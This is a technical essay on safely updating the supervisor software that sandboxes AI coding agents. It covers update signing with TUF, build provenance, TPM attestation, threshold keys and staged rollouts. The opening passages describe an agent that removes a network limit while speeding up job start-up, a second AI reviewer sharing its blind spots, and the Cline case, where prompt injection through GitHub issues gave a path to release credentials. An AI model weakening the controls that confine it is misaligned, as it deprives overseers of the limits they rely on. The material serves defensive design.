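An agent working on the billing program can't edit the supervisor, because the supervisor's code is in another project. But suppose an engineer gives an agent the supervisor's project and asks it to make jobs start faster. The agent notices that loading the network rules takes time, so it loads them after the first command instead, and that command runs without them. A second agent reviews the change, sees that the tests pass and approves it. An automated process then sends the new version to all 50 hosts.

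From then on, every job, including later jobs that work on the supervisor, starts with a short period of unrestricted network access. Neither agent had to break out of a sandbox or intend harm. An attacker could have caused the same change deliberately by injecting a prompt through a document in the project.

Using a second agent to review supervisor changes helps less than it may seem to, because two copies of the same model may overlook the same things. Suppose agents propose three changes a year that seriously weaken a limit. A reviewer that independently catches 90% of such changes would miss about one every three years. But if neither copy recognises half of the harmful changes, and the reviewer catches 90% of the rest, about 1.65 would get through each year. These figures are invented, but the same problem affects any two reviewers with shared blind spots, including two people with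 the same training.

The October 2026 incidents at OpenAI showed that agents sometimes weaken the controls around them. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes the nearest published case involving a release process, which happened at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. In December 2025 Cline began using an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run shell commands, so a stranger could use a report to make the agent run code.

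The agent had no permission to change Cline's source code. But it shared temporary storage with the process that builds Cline's nightly releases, which held the credentials for publishing them. An attacker could use that storage to get from the agent to the build process. The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong one. The management page it checked showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked.

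On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a separate, legitimate program, on users' computers. Cline found no malicious code and no changes to the main program, so the practical harm was small, but an attacker could have used the same credential to publish a malicious version.

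In this case the agent's own permissions looked modest, but it created a path to credentials that could deploy the unauthorised release. It didn't write, review or deploy that release itself. Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using shared storage in any process that handles publishing credentials. The example company should also check what its agents' jobs share with its release process, including storage, build machines and accounts.

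Banning AI-written code from the supervisor would be simpler, but it may not be realistic for long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This suggests that a company with similar habits would have to make a deliberate exception for its supervisor, though it doesn't show that Claude writes, reviews or deploys changes to the software that confines it. Agents can also help secure the supervisor, since a model skilled enough to find unknown flaws in a virtual machine could find flaws there before an attacker does.

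The company can let agents propose changes to the supervisor and look for bugs in it, as long as people keep control of the later steps. Someone who understands the start-up order should approve each change, and the release process should run on machines and accounts that no agent's job can reach. The tests should run under the old supervisor, because a new supervisor that has lost a limit might also misreport the test results.

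### The risk of never updating

Turning off remote updates altogether would leave a supervisor with every flaw that anyone finds in it. Claude Code's users needed new versions to be safe from its start-up flaws, and faster updates would have prevented two of the three virtual machine escapes that Trail of Bits counted. However, customers who already had Orion and ignored its updates between March and June 2020 did avoid the malicious code.

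Kaseya's customers suffered from a delayed fix. Dutch researchers had reported flaws in VSA in April 2021, and Kaseya was still repairing them when the criminals attacked in July. OpenAI was also partway through rolling out a fix when it was attacked in May 2026. After the Axios incident, it had begun sending its computers new settings that would have blocked the malicious TanStack package, but the two employees' computers hadn't received them yet.

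One of those settings was a minimum age for new packages. A company that waits before installing a release gives others time to discover that it is bad. The cases above show how far that helps:

| Bad release | Time until discovery or removal | Would a one-day wait have avoided it? | Would a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 40 minutes to about 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | Yes | Yes |
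| Cline, 2026 | About 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Daemon Tools, 2026 | About 27 days from the first altered version | No | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Roughly 5 to 9 months | No | No |

A one-day wait would have avoided the same three cases as a seven-day wait, although five cases are too few to decide how long to wait. Waiting works only if other people install the release first and notice the problem, so it helps with LiteLLM and other public libraries but not with the company's own supervisor, which nobody else runs. If the company waits a week before installing its own version 42, it learns nothing unless it tests the release during that week.

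The wait also delays repairs. If a library's new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, a seven-day rule leaves 50 hosts exposed for seven more days. The company needs a faster path for urgent fixes, with a named person who reads the change and confirms that the flaw is real. Without that check, an attacker could skip the wait by labeling a malicious release "urgent".

Updating by hand would close the remote route, but it would take a lot of work. If an engineer needs 30 minutes for each host, updating 50 hosts takes 25 hours, and monthly updates take 300 hours a year. Staff would probably start to postpone fixes. The files would also still come from the same build system, so updating by hand would not stop a malicious build like the one at SolarWinds.

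For the example company, remote updates are the smaller risk if it limits what each update can change. The company could let feature flags and live policy changes tighten a job's limits but never loosen them. An attacker could still use these changes to stop jobs, but not to free them from their limits. The company could also update the egress proxy and the watchdog through a separate process, with different keys and staff, so that a bad supervisor version wouldn't also disable the two programs that can cut off its jobs.

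## Verifying that an update is genuine and authorised

Each of the example company's 50 hosts runs a small updater program that downloads new versions of the supervisor and decides whether to install them. Before installing a version, the updater should verify that the file came unaltered from the company's release process and that the right people approved it for these hosts.

### Checksums and signatures

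A cryptographic checksum, or hash, is a short value computed from a file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a host that has the correct hash can detect any change to the file. But many publishers store their list of hashes on the same server as the files. An attacker who can replace the supervisor there can also replace the list, so that the altered file matches it. A host can use such a list to detect a damaged download, but the list is no evidence of who made the file.

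go-tool-base's *Secure releases*, the documentation of a toolkit for writing programs that update themselves, calls this the "same-origin trust gap". The remedy is to sign the list with a key that the publisher keeps off the server. go-tool-base's *Remote update checksum verification* (2026) sets out the order of work. The release process signs the list, and the installed program checks that signature against a public key built into it. Only then does the program read the list and compare the hash of the download.

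The public key has to reach the host by some other route. According to *Verify release artifacts*, NVIDIA publishes a list of hashes, a signature and the public key with each release of its Fleet Intelligence software. A customer who takes all three from one place is exposed again, because an attacker who controls that place can replace them all. In Snyk's *Verifying CLI standalone binaries*, the checking tool reports a good signature but warns that nothing indicates that the signature belongs to the claimed owner. The example company can avoid this problem by building its public key into the updater when it first installs a host.

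An encrypted connection to the download server doesn't replace a signature. According to LWN's report of a talk by the security researcher Justin Cappos, such a connection requires the private key to be on the server, where an attacker who takes over the server can use it.

### The Update Framework

Even when an update file is signed, an attacker can give the host an old version whose signature is still valid, or hide the new version. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) write that an updater has to authenticate an update's content and check that it is the latest and that the files describing it belong together. The popular updaters they examined relied on a single key to sign each file, and none used signed files to show that an update was current.

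Their solution was The Update Framework (TUF), now an open specification. TUF divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file. The table shows how the example company could assign these roles. The lifetimes come from *Tool release metadata v1*, which sets out how the open-source project Morphir applies TUF to its own tools.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Who holds the keys | Longest lifetime |
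|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many must sign | Three people, offline; two must sign | 366 days |
| Targets | The size and hash of each approved supervisor, image and policy file | Three other people, offline; two must sign | 30 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | One release machine | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot file | One online server | 24 hours |

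TUF's specification recommends keeping the snapshot key offline too. If the snapshot metadata expires after seven days, somebody would have to fetch the key every week to sign a new version. Samuel and colleagues, who called this the release role, accept automated signing for it because a thief can do little with that key alone.

The division of keys matters most after a theft. Suppose an attacker controls the download server and steals the timestamp key. The attacker can keep signing statements that an old snapshot is the latest, which hides version 42 of the supervisor until that snapshot expires, at most seven days later. With the snapshot key as well, the attacker can hide it for up to 30 days. To install a false supervisor, the attacker needs those two keys and two of the three targets keys, or two root keys. But if the snapshot and timestamp machines automatically sign any new targets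 file, two targets keys are enough, because the attacker could upload a file and the company's own machines would add the remaining signatures.

### One update, check by check

Suppose the company releases version 42 of its supervisor. One host already has root file 3 and has last seen timestamp 900, snapshot 120 and targets 85. Its updater does the following:

1. It records the time and uses it for every expiry check in this run.
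2. It looks for root file 4. There isn't one, so it keeps file 3 and checks that it hasn't expired.
3. It downloads timestamp 901 and checks the signature, then that the version number isn't lower than 900, then the expiry time. If the number were still 900, there would be nothing new and the updater would stop.
4. It downloads snapshot 121 and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file. It checks the signature and version number, and refuses a snapshot that lists targets below 85 or omits a targets file that the last one listed. It then checks the expiry time.
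5. It downloads targets 86 and checks its hash if the snapshot gives one, then the signatures, version number and expiry time. Two different targets keys must have signed it, and two signatures from one key count once.
6. It downloads the supervisor, accepting no more bytes than targets 86 specifies, and compares the hash. Only then can the installer open the file.

If any check fails, the updater reports it, keeps the installed version and tries again later. The size limits, which apply to every download, stop a hostile server from filling the disk. The checks deal with the failures from the previous section as follows:

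| Failure | Check that stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | Two signatures required | The thief steals a second key |
| Hijacked control plane | Signatures from offline keys | The control plane can still send harmful jobs |
| Rollback | Version numbers | The current targets file may still list version 41 |
| Withheld update | Expiry times | The host reports the problem but remains on version 41 |
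| Mismatched components | The snapshot file and the hashes that link the files | The company may publish parts that don't work together |
| Malicious build | None | The signers approve a file that an attacker altered earlier |
| Faulty genuine update | None | Only testing or a cautious release can catch it |

TUF leaves it to the application to choose among approved files, so a hijacked control plane could tell hosts to install version 41 if that version is still approved. Morphir addresses this by giving each release a status. A "revoked" release can never become active again, and a computer that has received the revocation won't start that version, even offline. If version 42 is faulty, the company should therefore publish the old code as version 43, so that no version number goes down. It should revoke version 41 only once no host needs it, since a host that can't start its supervisor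 can't run jobs.

Morphir's rules also solve the problem from the previous section, where revoking a stolen key could stop a crashed supervisor from restarting. The computer does the full signature check when it installs a Morphir tool. At each later start, it only checks that the installed bytes haven't changed and that no known revocation applies. Expired metadata prevents new installations but doesn't stop an installed version from running.

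The expiry checks depend on the host's clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set the clock back can prevent a host from detecting that a file has expired. The version checks depend on the host's record of the versions it last received, so restoring its disk from a backup weakens them until the updater next fetches current files. The control plane can help in both cases by comparing each host's installed version with the intended one.

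A bug in the code can defeat a correct design. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) describes a flaw in go-tuf, a TUF library, that let a misconfigured or compromised repository set the number of required signatures to zero. The library then accepted files with no valid signature. *Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (Cappos and Pühringer, 2026) reworded the specification to make clear that the number must be at least one. An updater should enforce its own minimum, which is two for the example company's root and targets files.

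Morphir's maintainers found a less obvious weakness in their signing rules. Some accented characters have more than one valid encoding, and the rules converted them all to one standard form before computing a signature, so the same signature was valid for several different texts. Someone with the snapshot and timestamp keys could have served a targets file that differed from the one its owner signed. In November 2026 the maintainers decided that every program reading these files must reject text that isn't already in the standard form, though their own Rust program didn't yet do so.

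### Replacing keys

Suppose one of the three root key holders leaves the company. The remaining two sign root file 4, which lists a new key in place of hers. Hosts accept file 4 only if it has enough signatures to satisfy both the rules in file 3 and the rules in file 4. The first requirement prevents anyone from introducing new keys without the old ones, and the second prevents the company from publishing a root file that its new key holders can't sign.

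A host that was switched off when the latest root file was file 3 may come back online when the latest is file 7. It then fetches files 4, 5, 6 and 7 in order and checks each against the one before, so the company has to keep every old root file available. The company also has to sign a new root file before the year is out, or all 50 hosts will reject every update.

Fedora, a version of Linux, had no such procedure in August 2008, when an attacker broke into the server that signed its software. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the key that might have been stolen. If the attacker had the old key, users could not tell Fedora's replacement from one supplied by the attacker.

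TUF can't recover from the theft of two root keys in the example company, because the thief could sign a valid root file 4 that names only the thief's keys. The specification advises assuming that such an attacker has already taken over the machines. The company would have to reinstall all 50 hosts and deliver a new root file to them by some other route.

### How much a threshold helps

A threshold rule requires some minimum number of signatures. Suppose each of three keys has an independent 5% chance of being stolen over some period. The chance that thieves get exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance that they get all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A two-of-three rule therefore has a 0.725% chance of failing over that period, compared with 5% for a single key.

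The company can also lose keys, through a broken device or a forgotten password. If each key has a separate 5% chance of loss, the rules compare like this:

| Signatures required | Thieves can sign | The company can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Samuel and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from two of two keys as a minimum, even for small projects. Adding a third key, while still requiring only two signatures, takes little extra effort and makes the company far less likely to lock itself out.

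These figures hold only if the keys are independent. If two of the three are on the same laptop, stealing that laptop is enough, and the chance of failure returns to 5%. Samuel and colleagues point out that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key. A smaller overlap also raises the risk. Suppose the three holders keep their keys on separate devices, but one administrator can reset all the devices, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over that administrator's account. The total chance of failure becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%, nearly four times the original figure.

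An attacker may not need the signing keys. Around the time of the Fedora break-in, somebody got Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed the key was safe because it was in hardware that required physical access. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key. If all three of the example company's signers approve whatever hash the build server displays, an attacker who controls that server can get all three signatures, so each signer needs a separate reason to believe the file is right.

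### Evidence about how the file was made

Build provenance gives the signers one such reason. It is a signed statement that a file with a particular hash came from a particular version of the source code, by a particular build process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for such statements, and SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above having none:

- At Level 1, provenance exists, which helps to prevent mistakes, but anyone can easily forge it.
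- At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the provenance, so a reader can detect changes made after the build.
- At Level 3, the service also keeps its signing secrets away from the build's own steps and prevents one run from influencing another, which protects against tampering during the build.

Signed statements can also cover other steps in making software. The general-purpose in-toto format records who performed a step, what went into it and what came out. According to dfetch's *Verify release integrity*, this small project uses in-toto to record that its tests passed, and publishes a separate statement that its code review rules were in force when the change was merged.

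The attack on TanStack in May 2026, which reached two OpenAI employees' computers, shows that a malicious update can pass provenance checks. Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) reports that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, without stealing a password, and that all of them passed these checks. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that code in a stranger's proposed change altered a package cache that the release process later used. The altered files then ran inside the release process, obtained its temporary publishing token and published the malicious versions directly. The provenance named the correct project and process because the attack ran inside that project's release process.

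devtake calls this the first documented malicious package on npm, the public store for JavaScript, with valid Level 3 provenance. That label deserves some doubt. Level 3 requires that runs can't influence one another, and here one run altered a cache that another used. Either way, a host that checked only for valid provenance would have installed the packages.

Checking provenance would have been more useful in the Axios attack six weeks earlier. According to *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post on the personal blog AutoDoc Security Notes, someone used a stolen token to publish the malicious versions by hand, so those versions lacked the provenance that genuine releases carry. A check could have rejected them for that reason.

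In a reproducible build, the same source always produces the same bytes, because developers have removed variations such as embedded dates and random file order. Two teams can then build version 42 on separate machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, an attacker who controls only one of the machines hasn't altered the program. This comparison would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, and also the TanStack attack if the second machine didn't share the altered cache. It wouldn't expose malicious code in the source itself, or in a compiler or library that both teams used. Making a large program reproducible can also take a lot of work.

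A transparency log publicly records releases in an append-only list of signed statements, so that outsiders can detect any later change. The hashes of the entries are combined in pairs, repeatedly, until a single hash covers the whole list. Proving that one entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. If every host refuses a supervisor that isn't in the log, an attacker can't give one host a special version without leaving a public record of it.

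Sigstore, an open-source project, runs such a log and also issues signing certificates that last only minutes. An automated release process proves its identity, receives a certificate, signs the file and records the signature in the log. ShieldNet-360's *Verifying releases* notes that this leaves no long-lived signing key to leak. But anyone who can run code inside the release process can sign with its identity, which is roughly what happened to TanStack. PyPI's page for a Python version of TUF (2026) states that the file came from the listed publisher and links to a log entry, but does not say whether the code is safe.

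A log helps only if somebody reads it. According to devtake, TanStack's developers learned of their 84 false releases from an outsider and admitted that they did not monitor their own releases. The example company could compare every log entry for its supervisor with its list of planned releases and raise an alarm at any difference. If it doesn't want to reveal its release dates, it can keep a private log and have an outside organisation store copies of the log's overall hash.

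### Proving which supervisor a host is running

All of these checks happen before or during installation. A host that an attacker already controls can skip them and report that they passed. Remote attestation gives the control plane evidence that such a host can't easily forge. It usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the host:

1. When the host starts, its firmware computes the hash of the boot loader and sends it to the TPM before running it. The boot loader does the same for the kernel. This is called measured boot. The company also has to configure the kernel to measure the supervisor and its policy file, because Linux doesn't measure ordinary programs by default.
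2. The TPM hashes each measurement together with the current value of a register, and stores the result as the new value. Software can add measurements but can't set the register to a value of its choice, and only a restart resets it. A malicious program therefore can't erase the record of having loaded.
3. The control plane sends the host a random number. The TPM signs that number and its registers with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old answer.
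4. The control plane checks the signature and compares the registers with the values it expects from approved software.

If the values match, the control plane sends the host jobs and releases the keys that the egress proxy needs. If they don't, the host gets neither. It can still run any software, but it has no access to a billing project or payment key, as long as the company keeps no secrets on the host's disk. The control plane should repeat the check after every restart and before it renews the host's leases.

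A compromised host could try to pass the random number to a healthy host and return that host's answer. To prevent this, the control plane can encrypt the keys so that only the TPM that gave the answer can unlock them, and only while its registers hold the approved values.

Keeping the list of expected values current takes effort. If the company has two supervisor versions, three kernels and two firmware versions in use, a host can have any of 12 combinations. A TPM has several registers, so the company can record each component in a different one and approve seven values instead of 12. If the company updates the firmware but forgets to add the new value to the list, a healthy host would still look compromised and its ten jobs would be left without a machine.

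Attestation identifies code but doesn't show that it is safe. A host running version 41, which has a known flaw, still produces a valid attestation. So does a host running a supervisor that an attacker altered during the build, if the company approved that file's hash. The measurements also cover only what the host loaded, so if an attacker exploits a bug in the running supervisor to change its behaviour in memory, the registers stay the same.

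If the control plane keeps the list of approved values, an attacker who hijacks the control plane can add a false supervisor to the list. The company can instead put the list in the targets file, under the same two offline signatures as the supervisor. A separate key service, with its own administrators, should check the host's answer against that list before releasing any secret.

### Who may approve a change

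Cryptography can show that the holders of certain keys approved a file. The company still has to decide who holds the keys and what each one can approve.

Jobs should hold no signing or deployment credentials, even jobs that work on the supervisor's own code. The company should read this rule broadly, because at TanStack a cache that a stranger's code could write to was enough to compromise the release process. The supervisor's release process should therefore start each build from an empty cache.

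Policy files and feature flags need the same checks as code whenever they can loosen a limit. The company can list them in the targets file beside the supervisor, which gives them signatures, version numbers and expiry times without any new machinery. But waiting for two offline signatures would be a poor way to block a hostile address during an attack. TUF allows the targets role to delegate part of its authority, so that another key can sign only files under a particular path. The permissions might look like this:

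| Change | Approval that hosts require |
|---|---|
| Supervisor, base image, or a policy or flag that loosens a limit | Two of three targets keys |
| Policy or flag that only tightens limits | One key held by the engineer on call |
| Root or targets keys | Two of three root keys |
| Egress proxy and watchdog | Two keys from a separate team |
| One job's description | The control plane's online key, within the signed policy |

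TUF can restrict which files the on-call engineer can sign, but it doesn't check whether a policy is tighter than the last one. Each host has to compare the two and reject the new policy if it permits anything the old one didn't. Under the restriction in the last row, a hijacked control plane can still send a harmful job, but it can't give the job an address or a privilege that the signed policy forbids.

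### When a customer should approve updates too

If the company buys its supervisor from a provider instead of writing it, the provider's signature shows that a release is genuine, but the company may also want to approve the release before its 50 hosts install it. In Uptane, a version of TUF for cars, each car takes signed instructions from two repositories. One lists genuine software and keeps its most important keys offline, while the other, which is online, specifies what each car should install. The car installs a file only if both list it. The company could do the same by running the second repository, and each host's updater would then require signatures from both the provider and the company. TUF doesn't combine repositories in this way by itself, so the updater has to enforce the rule.

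If thieves have a 0.725% chance of defeating the provider's two-of-three rule and an independent 5% chance of stealing the company's single approval key, they would succeed at both about 0.036% of the time. The larger benefit may be the added time, because a company that tests each release before signing can find a fault the provider missed, and an attacker who takes over the provider can't change the company's hosts overnight.

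Providers have good reasons to update without asking customers. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Samuel and colleagues count hiding an update from a host as a successful attack because it gives attackers time to exploit known flaws. A customer who delays approving a fix also gives attackers that time. If approval takes ten days instead of one, the company's 50 hosts are exposed for a total of 500 host-days instead of 50. A provider whose customers choose their own versions also has to test every fix with many combinations of old components. And many customers can't judge a new supervisor, so they may come to approve updates routinely, just as Claude Code's users accepted nearly all permission prompts.

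Some providers let customers delay updates. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, updates itself in the background by default, and users can choose between immediate releases and a delayed stable schedule. But a delay doesn't stop a provider, or someone who has taken over the provider, from changing the software later.

The providers' case is strong for a service that runs on their own machines, because many customers share those machines and one customer's refusal would leave the others with an unfixed flaw. Customers can reasonably ask for notice of changes, and for provenance and log entries that they can check afterwards. The case is weaker when the supervisor runs on the customer's hosts with authority over the customer's files. There the company should keep the right to approve updates. In urgent cases, the provider could be allowed to stop new jobs on hosts with a serious flaw, but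 not to install anything. The company would lose working time if it was slow to approve a fix, but someone with a stolen provider key could not use it to install new code on the company's hosts.

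## Rolling out updates while jobs are running

When the updater has verified version 42, each of the example company's hosts still has ten jobs running under version 41. In June 2025, Anthropic described a similar problem with its Research feature, in which several agents work on one question. Agents may be at any point in their work when Anthropic deploys an update, so it can't move them all to the new version at once. Replacing a supervisor is harder, because there may be a moment during the change when nobody can stop a job.

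The company can let the jobs finish first, save and restore them, or hand them to the new supervisor while they run.

### Letting jobs finish first

Engineers call this draining a host:

1. The control plane stops sending new jobs to the host.
2. The ten running jobs continue under version 41 until they finish or reach a deadline.
3. The updater stops version 41, installs version 42 and runs a test job.
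4. If the test job passes, the control plane starts sending real jobs again.

Draining never leaves a real job unsupervised, because none runs during the change. Its main drawback is the time it takes. Suppose each job has between zero and two hours left, with every value equally likely. The average job finishes in an hour, but the host has to wait for the slowest of the ten, which takes about 1 hour 49 minutes on average. Each of the host's ten places is therefore empty for an average of about 49 minutes, and updating all 50 hosts this way loses about 409 job-hours. If version 42 fixes a security flaw, the jobs also keep running under a supervisor with that flaw until they finish.

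Anthropic avoids interrupting its agents by running the old and new versions at once and gradually shifting traffic to the new one, a method called rainbow deployment. The company could do the same on each host, with version 41 keeping its ten jobs and version 42 taking new ones. That would fill the empty places, but two programs would have authority over the host, and version 41's flaw would remain until its last job ended.

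### Saving and restoring jobs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a running job. To use one during an update, the company would take these steps:

1. The harness stops sending commands and waits briefly for the current one to finish.
2. The host supervisor pauses the microVM, and the egress proxy closes the job's connections.
3. The supervisor saves the microVM's memory and disk.
4. The updater replaces the supervisor.
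5. The new supervisor restores each job with its limits, refreshes its clock, random numbers and tokens, and repeats the readiness check.
6. The proxy restores the job's network access.

A paused job can't do anything, so the danger comes in step 5. If a microVM resumes before the new supervisor can control it, the job runs unsupervised. Restoring network access last prevents such a job from sending anything out.

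Ten microVMs hold about 19.5 GB at the memory density of DeepSeek's platform. A disk that reads and writes 1 GB a second would need about 20 seconds to save them and another 20 to load them.

The saved memory and disk have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on checkpoints for agents, lists several common methods that save files but not running processes, including Git copies and Docker images. If a supervisor restores only the files, a process that is still running may have file contents in memory that no longer exist on the disk. *Planarian* (2026) saves both for agents in containers, using the Linux tool CRIU for the processes and the ZFS file system for the files. A microVM snapshot can also save both, but it includes the guest supervisor, which may be too old to work with version 42.

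*TenonAgent* (2026) deletes the sandbox between two commands and rebuilds it from the base image and the job's saved files, without saving running processes. This is safe only if the conversation is stored outside the sandbox, the files worth keeping are in designated folders, and the last command and everything it started have ended. Later commands also can't depend on a background program, an open connection or a shell session from an earlier one. If a job doesn't meet all these conditions, TenonAgent keeps its sandbox running. The billing job would qualify during a simple edit, but not if its tests kept a database running between commands.

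### Handing jobs to the new supervisor

With a handover, the jobs never stop:

1. The updater starts version 42 beside version 41. Version 42 runs a test job of its own but can't yet control the other ten.
2. Version 41 stops accepting commands from the harness and records how much of each job's output it has passed on.
3. Version 41 passes its open connections to version 42. Linux lets one process give another an open connection, so the guest supervisors don't have to reconnect.
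4. Version 42 compares each job's limits with the signed policy, confirms that it can pause each microVM and starts renewing the leases.
5. Version 41 exits.

Between steps 3 and 4, there may be no supervisor that can stop a job. If both versions instead act as the one in charge, each might run the same test payment. To prevent this, the updater can give each new supervisor a higher number than the last, and the proxy and the guest supervisors can reject commands from any supervisor except the one with the highest number.

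The company's microVMs run as separate services, so it could also restart the supervisor and let the new version reattach to them. That is easier to build than a live handover, but nobody can pause a job during the roughly five seconds the supervisor takes to start. Claude Code's supervisor works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, it runs a developer's background sessions, and their state stays on disk through automatic updates and supervisor restarts. Shutting down the computer still stops the sessions.

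| Method | Time before version 42 controls the host | Work lost | Suitable for a new host kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining | About 1 hour 49 minutes | None, unless a job reaches the deadline | Yes |
| Checkpoint and restore | About 45 seconds, plus any reboot | Open connections | Only if snapshots also load under the new kernel |
| Handover or restart | Seconds | Little or none | No, because a reboot stops every microVM |

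The company should drain hosts for routine updates and use a restart or handover for urgent fixes to the supervisor alone.

With any of these methods, a job should lose its network access and credentials if supervision lapses. The 30-second leases already ensure this. A restart that takes five seconds finishes before any lease expires, so a normal update doesn't interrupt any jobs. If version 42 never starts, the proxy cuts off all ten jobs within 30 seconds.

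The company shouldn't build a maintenance mode that suspends the leases to keep a slow update from breaking downloads. An attacker who could start or imitate an update could use this mode to keep jobs online with nobody watching them. A failed download does much less harm, and the harness can retry it.

### Two slots and an automatic return

A host can keep two complete system images in separate parts of its disk, called slots A and B. Suppose it is running version 41 from slot A:

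1. The updater writes version 42 to slot B and compares the result with the signed hash. Slot A is unchanged, so a power cut at this point does no harm.
2. After draining the host, the updater tells the boot loader to try slot B up to three times, then restarts the machine.
3. The updater runs health checks on version 42.
4. If the checks pass within ten minutes, the updater marks slot B as good. If they don't, the host restarts and tries again, and after the third failure the boot loader returns to slot A.

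The boot loader counts each boot attempt before it begins, so the host returns to slot A even if version 42 crashes before the updater can start. A hardware timer can restart a host that freezes.

A health check that only confirms that the supervisor is running would miss the worst faults. The updater should have the supervisor start a test job, repeat the forbidden connection and the forbidden write from the readiness check, and pause the job. The updater should also download a small file through the update channel, because a host that can't fetch updates can't receive a repair. It should evaluate the results itself, using the proxy's log for the connection test, since a faulty supervisor might falsely report success.

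Saved data can make a rollback fail. If version 42 converts the host's job records to a format that version 41 can't read, the host may return to slot A and fail again. Version 42 should therefore keep the old records until the updater has marked the new version as good.

When only the supervisor program changes, the host can keep the old and new versions in separate folders and switch between them without rebooting. Suppose the updater gives version 42 a minute to pass its checks, version 42 fails, and the updater takes five seconds to restart version 41. The jobs lose network access for 35 to 45 seconds, but the watchdog leaves their microVMs alone because it waits 240 seconds.

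### How a minimum permitted version resolves the conflict with rollback protection

TUF's version checks reject old software, but an automatic rollback has to start an older version. If the host always allowed rollbacks, an attacker could bring back version 41 by crashing version 42 during its health checks. Without rollbacks, a faulty version 42 would leave the host with no supervisor.

The company can resolve this by signing two numbers, the version it currently offers and the minimum permitted version, which is the oldest a host may start. The updater continues to refuse old downloads, while the boot loader may start any installed version at or above the minimum. The host should store the minimum in a counter in its TPM, the security chip described earlier, because software can raise such a counter but not lower it. If the minimum were stored only on the disk, an attacker could bring back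 an older minimum by restoring an old copy of the disk.

Suppose the minimum is 40 when the company releases version 42. If version 42 fails on a host, the host can return to version 41. Once version 42 has run well on all 50 hosts, each updater copies it into the second slot. The company then raises the minimum to 42, which prevents version 41 from starting. Raising the minimum before copying would leave each host with only one usable slot.

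If attackers are already exploiting the flaw in version 41, letting jobs run under it even briefly is too risky. The company can then raise the minimum at once and let older images start only in a repair mode, which runs the updater but no jobs. A host where version 42 fails loses ten places until the company releases version 43, but it exposes nobody's code.

### An updater that depended on its own patient

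An update can disable a service without anyone noticing. In *My Auto-Update Killed the Agent It Was Supposed to Upgrade*, Agent Paaru describes running an AI agent through OpenClaw with automatic updates turned on. The agent stopped replying after an update, and later stopped again, even though the service had a systemd setting, "Restart=always", that was supposed to bring it back.

According to the logs, the service stopped during an update attempt, recorded a failure and stayed down until someone started it by hand hours later. The logs don't show which step failed, but Agent Paaru infers that the update stopped the service and then failed before launching the script that would have restarted it. That explanation is plausible because systemd doesn't automatically restart a service it was told to stop.

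This anecdote comes from one small installation and can't show how often such failures happen. But a larger system with the same design would fail in the same way, because the update also stopped the program responsible for the repair. Agent Paaru turned off automatic updates and recommends a separate updater that checks the service after each update and, if the check fails, restores the old version or raises an alarm.

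The example company has a separate updater on each host, but the updater needs updates too. The company should never change the updater and the supervisor in the same release. If a new updater fails, the supervisor can still report the problem to the control plane, and the boot loader can return to the old image.

### A staged rollout over 50 hosts

In a staged rollout, the company installs version 42 on a few hosts and continues only if they stay healthy. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of appearing on each host, independently of the others. The chance that it appears on none of the first 5 hosts is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the company has a 41% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to about 90% takes 22 hosts.

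| Hosts with version 42 | Fault appears on 50% of hosts | On 10% | On 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 10% |
| 22 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 36% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 64% |

Updating a few hosts is enough to catch a fault that affects half the machines, but even a full rollout may not reveal a rare fault.

Faults often aren't independent across hosts, so the company can catch more of them by choosing the first five hosts carefully. If a fault affects all hosts with one kind of network card and no others, it will show up in the first five only if at least one of them has that card. The first five should therefore cover as many hardware types, kernel versions and kinds of job as possible.

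The company could use this schedule:

| Stage | Hosts with version 42 | Jobs exposed | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 1 day |
| 3 | 22 | 220 | 2 days |
| 4 | 50 | 500 | None |

The waits add up to 76 hours. One failed limit test should stop the rollout, because even one job running without its limits is a security problem. For ordinary crashes, the company can compare the updated hosts with those still on version 41, which would also reveal an outage unrelated to the update.

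Policy files and feature flags that loosen limits should go through the same stages, because CrowdStrike's faulty settings file reached all its customers at once. The company can put the schedule in the signed targets file and have each updater enforce it, so that a hijacked control plane couldn't send a new version to all 50 hosts on the first day.

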